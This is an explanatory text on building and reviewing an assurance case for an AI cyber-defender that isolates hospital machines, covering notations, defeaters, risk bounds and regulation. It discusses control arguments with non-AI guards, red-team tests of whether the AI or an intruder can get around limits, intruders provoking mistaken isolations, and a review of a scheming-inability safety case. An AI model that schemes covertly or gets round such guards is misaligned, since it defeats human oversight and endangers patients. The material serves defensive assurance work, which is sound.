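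The hospital group can look for silent changes by giving the model the same 200 old alerts every day, with tools that return stored data. If variation between runs changes 2% of an unchanged model's answers, the group would expect about 4 differences a day, and would see 12 or more by chance less than once in three years. The set should include plenty of alerts about critical assets such as login servers, because a change that affects only those would hardly show in a random sample.

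A contract can require the supplier to keep a named version available, give 30 days' notice of any change and include the version in every response. The program that enforces the limits can then require approval for every isolation as soon as the version changes. Urgent updates to lists of known threats cannot wait 30 days, but the group can install them on a few office laptops first. If the supplier refuses these terms, the group could run a model on its own computers, where nobody else can change it, but it would have to keep the model up to date itself. If it can do neither, it should allow unsupervised action only where the run-time limits alone would keep the harm acceptable, whichever model is running.

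## Writing and judging the assurance case

By this stage the hospital group has a hazard analysis, a back-test, red-team reports, results from the replica and months of shadow logs. In the assurance case, the group argues that this evidence, taken together, shows that the AI defender should be allowed to isolate ward machines unsupervised, though no single item is enough to show it. The group sets out the argument so that people who did not collect the evidence can check every step.

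### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the AI defender cannot act on the login server without approval". Evidence is something a reader can inspect, such as a test log. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is easy to leave out. For example, a log of refused requests supports the claim about the login server only if testers used the same program that now guards the live network and every request has to pass through it. These conditions are side claims, and each needs its own evidence.

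Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, describe two common notations. Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) has just the three elements in its name. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six, which the hospital group might use like this:

| GSN element | Meaning | Example at the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that needs support | The AI defender never acts on a critical asset without approval |
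| Strategy | How the goal breaks down into smaller goals | Argue separately about the program that refuses requests, the list it uses and other routes to the EDR |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The log of 320 refused requests |
| Context | Information that fixes what the goal means | The list of 40 critical assets |
| Assumption | A statement the writers accept without support | No intruder has an administrator's EDR password |
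| Justification | Why a strategy is suitable | The EDR accepts requests only through the routes in its documentation |

A GSN diagram uses one kind of arrow to link a goal to whatever supports it and another to attach the context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, in GSN.

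A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as a replica run in which the AI defender did isolate the login server. An *undercutting* defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that the claim is false, such as the testers having used last month's list of critical assets. The group would respond to the replica run by changing the system or narrowing the claim, and to the outdated list by repeating the test.

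### Choosing a method

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides argument templates for autonomous systems that contain machine learning, with a self-driving vehicle as the example. The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor that uses machine learning, and later changes to the system. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) paid for the work, which was done at the consultancy Adelard.

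The monitor template fits an AI defender best. It surrounds the learned component with guards that contain no AI. An environment guard looks for inputs unlike those the system was built for, a health guard checks whether small changes to the input change the model's answer, and a behaviour guard rejects outputs outside a permitted range. The hospital group's program for refusing requests is a behaviour guard. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a guard and the component it watches may fail together if they depend on the same input. They also note that an attacker might deliberately trigger the guards to degrade the system, but they leave the wider threat from attackers out of scope, so the hospital group has to add that part itself.

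Researchers at the University of York have published two methods that set out the work to be done as well as the argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) covers only the machine learning component. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each ends with a part of the argument to fill in. AMLAS assumes the system's safety requirements are already set and focuses on supervised learning that finishes before use. This suits a classifier trained in-house, but for a rented language model, the supplier holds most of the records that the data and training stages require. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to agents trained by trial and error, though its only example so far is a delivery vehicle.

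The other York method, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole autonomous system in eight stages. It splits the top claim into safety inside the operating context that the developers defined and safety outside it. Operation outside that context is easy to forget, and for the AI defender it includes times when the maintenance calendar is missing or a newly acquired hospital is joining the network. SACE covers only work done before deployment, so the group needs a separate argument about monitoring in service.

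In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) focus on the quality of the reasoning. They want each step to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. Any gap becomes an explicit side claim. They call a case *indefeasible* when its writers have searched thoroughly for defeaters and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion.

They also ask how well evidence separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe, for evidence e and claim c, is

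[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

The measure is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the group claims that disasters happen once in ten years, and its evidence is one year without a disaster. If disasters happened once in five years, a year without one would be almost as likely, at 82% instead of 90%, so the measure is only 0.05. Now suppose the group claims that the program refuses all 320 forbidden requests, and testers have tried every one and seen it refused. That result would be impossible if the claim were false, so the measure is 1.

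Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers into the formula and instead use it to prompt questions. Their approach is not yet common. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence in a case.

The hospital group can combine these methods. It can take the outline of its assurance case from SACE and the argument about run-time limits from the Dstl monitor template, use AMLAS for any classifier it trains, and have reviewers apply the questions from Assurance 2.0.

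### Why the group cannot argue that its AI defender is harmless

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have been able to use the simpler argument that a model is not capable enough to add unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues provide a template for this argument. The developer identifies the easiest ways the model could help an attacker, turns each into test tasks, and shows that the model does badly at them. A model that cannot help a beginner with basic attacks is unlikely to enable harder ones. The argument is meant to hold even without safeguards.

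An AI defender must be able to isolate devices to be useful, but the ability that lets it stop ransomware also lets it cut off a laboratory. The group therefore needs an argument that doesn't rely on the system being unable to do serious harm, which *Safety Cases* (2024) calls *inability*. The paper describes three other arguments: *control*, where measures around the system prevent a catastrophe; *trustworthiness*, where the system behaves well although it could do great harm; and *deference*, where credible AI advisers vouch for the system.

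Control is the only realistic choice for the hospital group. To argue trustworthiness, the group would have to show that the model behaves well in situations that nobody has tested. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists the lack of formal safety guarantees under distribution shift or manipulation as the key limitation of autonomous incident response. Deference would require a second assurance case, for the adviser. The group's argument therefore has to cover the model, its limits and the staff together, in line with the whole-system approach that *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) advocates.

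### The hospital group's case

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) suggests a general form for the top claim: within its defined scope, the system achieves its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. The outcomes belong in the claim because a defender that never acts would pose no risk of mistaken isolations. To define the scope, Kang and colleagues list the assets the system may act on, the times when it may act, the sensitivity of the data involved and the permitted actions. The hospital group might write:

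*When it isolates office, ward and laboratory machines without approval, at the group's present hospitals and outside planned maintenance, the tested version of the AI defender will cause a disaster less than once in ten years, stop urgent work in fewer than 1 in 100 isolations, and contain at least as large a share of attacks in time as analysts alone.*

The context defines a disaster as all the hospitals losing their logins, or anything equally serious. Six smaller claims support the top one:

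| Sub-claim | Main evidence | What the evidence can bear |
|---|---|---|
| Staff know the serious ways in which an isolation can do harm | Two teams' hazard lists, past outages, service-desk calls | Good support for known hazards, none for completeness: the two teams' lists suggested that about four hazards were still missing |
| Ordinary mistakes rarely stop urgent work | 300 proposals without such an error, calls to users, timed rollbacks | A statistical bound, for the kinds of machine and the months in the sample |
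| Disasters are rarer than one in ten years | Tests of all 320 forbidden requests, an audit of the list, a year of proposals | Near certainty about the program, less about the list, very little about the model |
| The AI defender contains attacks at least as well as analysts | A randomised comparison with planted attacks, red-team times | A fair estimate for the techniques the testers used, but no limit on what a better attacker could do |
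| Neither the AI defender nor an intruder can get around the limits | A review of every permission, planted instructions, impossible tasks | Strong support from the review if it is complete; failed break-in attempts show only how hard the testers tried |
| Staff will notice when any of these claims stops being true | Rehearsed alarms, daily replay of old alerts, the supplier's contract | Support for changes that someone anticipated |

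The back-test's figures of 99% and 0.1% are not the main evidence for any of these. They only helped the group reject worse versions and plan its workload.

Another side claim is that the six sub-claims are enough. A reviewer can test it by asking what could still go wrong if all six were true. For example, an update to the AI defender's own software could crash every workstation without isolating any, much as CrowdStrike's faulty rules did. The top claim covers only harm from isolations, so a director who read it as "the product is safe" would be mistaken. The group should widen the claim and add a seventh sub-claim about updates, with evidence from trial installations on a few machines.

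### How a blocking rule supports the claim about disasters

Suppose the AI defender requested 8,000 isolations during a year of shadow running and approval, and staff found none that would have caused a disaster. Some requests concerned critical assets, but each time another machine could have taken over the work. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the disaster rate is 3/8,000 per request. If the EDR carried out every request, that bound would be three disasters a year, which is 30 times the target.

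The program that refuses requests against critical assets changes the calculation, because a disaster now takes two failures. The AI defender has to make a disastrous request, and the target has to be missing from the protected list. Staff can estimate how often assets are missing from their records of network changes. Forty critical assets make 14,600 asset-days a year. If the list lacked an asset that was in service on 292 of those, the chance that a given asset is missing at a given moment is 2%. The bound is then

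8,000 × 3/8,000 × 0.02 = 0.06 disasters a year,

or about one in 17 years. This meets the target although the model is no better than before.

Now suppose a reviewer looks up the 292 days and finds that they all belong to newly installed servers that waited weeks for someone to add them to the list. The AI defender also tends to misjudge new machines, because their behaviour is unlike anything in its training data. The two failures are therefore not independent, and the group cannot simply multiply their probabilities. Instead of the 2%, it needs the chance that an asset is missing from the list *given that* the AI defender has made a disastrous request about it. That chance could be anything up to 100%:

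| Assumption | Upper bound on disasters a year |
|---|---|
| No blocking rule | 3 |
| Blocking rule, 2% of assets missing, independent failures | 0.06 |
| One disastrous request in five concerns an unlisted asset | 0.6 |
| Every disastrous request concerns an unlisted asset | 3 |
| Independent failures, but a new model every quarter | 0.24 |

The last row reflects a different defeater. If the group retrains the model every three months, each version has a record of only about 2,000 requests, and the bound rises to one disaster in about four years.

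The target of 0.1 disasters a year allows little dependence between disastrous requests and gaps in the asset list. No more than 1 in 30 disastrous requests may concern an unlisted asset. An intruder can raise that share by finding an unlisted server and provoking the AI defender into isolating it.

More frequent checks of the list would shorten the gap but not close it. The group could close it by blocking network traffic to each new server until that server is on the list. To test this, staff could deploy 90 new servers of different types in the replica, and testers could request the isolation of each one. If the program refuses all 90 requests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 30 on its failure rate for new servers. That just meets the target without any assumption of independence, as long as older assets stay on the list.

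Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the group can claim the combined result with only 90% confidence. To claim 95% confidence overall, it would have to calculate each bound at 97.5%, which would raise the number of test servers to about 135.

### How a reviewer tests the case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals the model's developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

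Each reviewer first read the case alone to avoid being influenced by the others. They then checked its scope, modelled the system, worked out for themselves how severe harm could occur, and searched each element of the argument for defeaters. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against important parts of the original.

The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google. They also disputed a central premise, that a misaligned AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. They cited two failures that involved no stealth: the CrowdStrike outage and the 2012 losses at Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million after its faulty code sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The reviewers judged that the test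 results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the ability in real use.

Barrett and colleagues applied the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make one. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote *Assurance 2.0*, also co-wrote the review, so it is not independent evidence for that method. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence with the method's formulas found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful. The counterexamples are convincing regardless of the method that produced them.

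A reviewer at the hospitals could start a counter-case with the claim "the AI defender will close a hospital within a year" and look for the most plausible way this could happen. The search might well lead to the unlisted servers. A counter-case also counteracts confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous results as support for what one already believes. People who have spent a year on the AI defender may take a lack of complaints as proof that it does no harm, when nurses have been complaining to the service desk all along. Evidence supports a claim only if a different result would have made the group drop the claim, so the reviewer can ask what that result would have been for each piece of evidence.

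Another common fault is using evidence from a different setting. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the means of judging whether a test has passed. The developers validated it thoroughly, but on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since, that validation does not show how well the oracle judges the changed parts. Rollback tests from before an EDR update have the same weakness, and so does a supplier's precision figure from other customers' networks.

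Suppliers may also offer accuracy as proof of safety, so the reviewer should ask which devices the remaining mistakes affect. Suppose a new version makes 73 mistaken isolations a year instead of 7,300. If they all affect laptops, at £200 each, the yearly cost of mistakes falls from £1.46 million to about £15,000. But if one of the 73 isolates the login server, the cost is over £2 million, which is more than the old version's mistakes cost.

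Language models may take over some of this work. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores automatic review of assurance cases written in GSN. A model could check that every goal leads to evidence, but a model from the same supplier as the AI defender might miss the same problems the defender misses.

### Whether assurance cases make anyone safer

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which should have revealed the design flaws behind the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in his official review in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork.

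*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists related complaints from researchers and practitioners: too little guidance on building arguments, confirmation bias, dependence on a good regulatory culture, and poor treatment of uncertainty. Security assurance cases may be weaker still. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) found a notable absence of quality checks for them in the literature.

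Critics have extended the argument to frontier AI. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and says developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues argue that a developer needs only one compelling case, after which testing can stop. Feakins and colleagues reply that both describe bad practice. In established safety engineering, people begin the case at the start of development, build it from evidence about risk as they go, and keep revising it until the system retires. Feakins and colleagues call the alternative "paper safety", and fault many frontier-AI cases for arguing only at deployment that tests found nothing wrong. They also criticise the template by Goemans and colleagues for attaching evidence directly to a claim about novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two.

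The reply defends the method but does not show that organisations usually follow it well. The Nimrod's flawed safety case came from an industry with long experience. Feakins and colleagues do not compare accident rates with and without safety cases, and long use in nuclear power and aviation is only indirect evidence that cases prevent accidents. Researchers in the field who were asked for *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* disagreed on whether safety cases would do much for frontier AI.

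*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage, and that AI agents undermine all three assumptions. The paper still counts assurance cases among the most important tools, provided that their owners track changed assumptions and the events that make a case invalid. At the hospitals, each trigger for re-approval should therefore be listed with the sub-claims it reopens. A new model reopens the claims about ordinary mistakes, disasters and attacks, but not the 320 refusal tests.

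### Who decides what is tolerable

None of the methods sets the figure of one disaster in ten years. SACE takes a definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input. AMLAS suggests deriving it from the performance of an existing system, from standards, or from people who know the setting. For the hospitals, the existing system is the SOC without the AI defender, so the group should find out how often analysts' mistakes and delays have disrupted care.

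Feakins and colleagues explain that a risk owner, or duty holder, decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. At the hospitals, the risk owner should be a named director responsible for patient care as well as IT, because the patients bear most of the harm. Neither the supplier nor the staff who built the case should make this decision.

In Britain the usual test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The owner has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. At 0.06 disasters a year and £2 million each, the expected loss is at most £120,000 a year. Suppose an extra login server costing £150,000 a year would cut the rate to 0.01, saving £100,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it, but under ALARP the group should probably buy it, because a cost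 of 1.5 times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. If the server cost £5 million a year, the group could reasonably refuse. No fixed ratio defines gross disproportion, and the £2 million leaves out harm to patients, which strengthens the argument for buying the server.

ALARP also means that reaching the target is not enough. If the group can easily protect new servers by keeping them out of service until they are on the list, it should do so even if the bound is already below 0.1.

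### What law and standards require in late 2026

Standards in other fields already call for assurance cases. *LLMs as Judges* lists ISO 26262 for road vehicles, DO-178C for aircraft software, ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles and UL 4600 for autonomous products. The US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of infusion pumps to submit an assurance case. None of these requirements was written for AI defenders, but a hospital that lets an AI defender isolate a pump from the network should check whether the pump's assurance case assumes a network connection.

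The European Union's AI Act would matter if the group used the AI defender in the EU. It requires risk management, data governance and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of critical infrastructure. Recital 55, in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity "should not qualify as safety components". An AI defender intended only for the cybersecurity of, say, a water company's network therefore probably falls outside that category.

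The exemption applies only to products *solely* for cybersecurity, and it stands in a recital, which guides interpretation but does not override the Act's articles. The definition of a safety component, which a 2026 amendment rewrote, covers components that have a safety function and components whose failure endangers health and safety, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, whether a component has a safety function depends on the purpose the provider intends. But the European Commission gives the example of a crop-spraying system that is meant to save chemicals and could still endanger people nearby. By the same reasoning, an AI defender inside a medical device might count as a safety component if its mistakes could stop treatment. In a preliminary reading, the Commission treated AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected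 devices as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission*. Suppliers of such devices should take legal advice before they rely on the recital.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for others, but has left the duties for the listed high-risk categories unchanged. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the reform more cosmetic than real and says the EU mainly gained time.

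An exemption from the high-risk rules would not settle who is responsible when a mistaken isolation harms someone. Kang and colleagues propose seven conditions that an organisation could meet to show it took due care, including a declared scope, independent evaluation, tamper-evident logs, and incident reports after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days. The scheme helps investigators establish which safeguard failed and who could have prevented the failure, but it gives no legal immunity. If the AI defender isolated a new login server that nobody had added to the protected list, much of the responsibility would fall on the hospital group, even though the supplier's model made the mistake.
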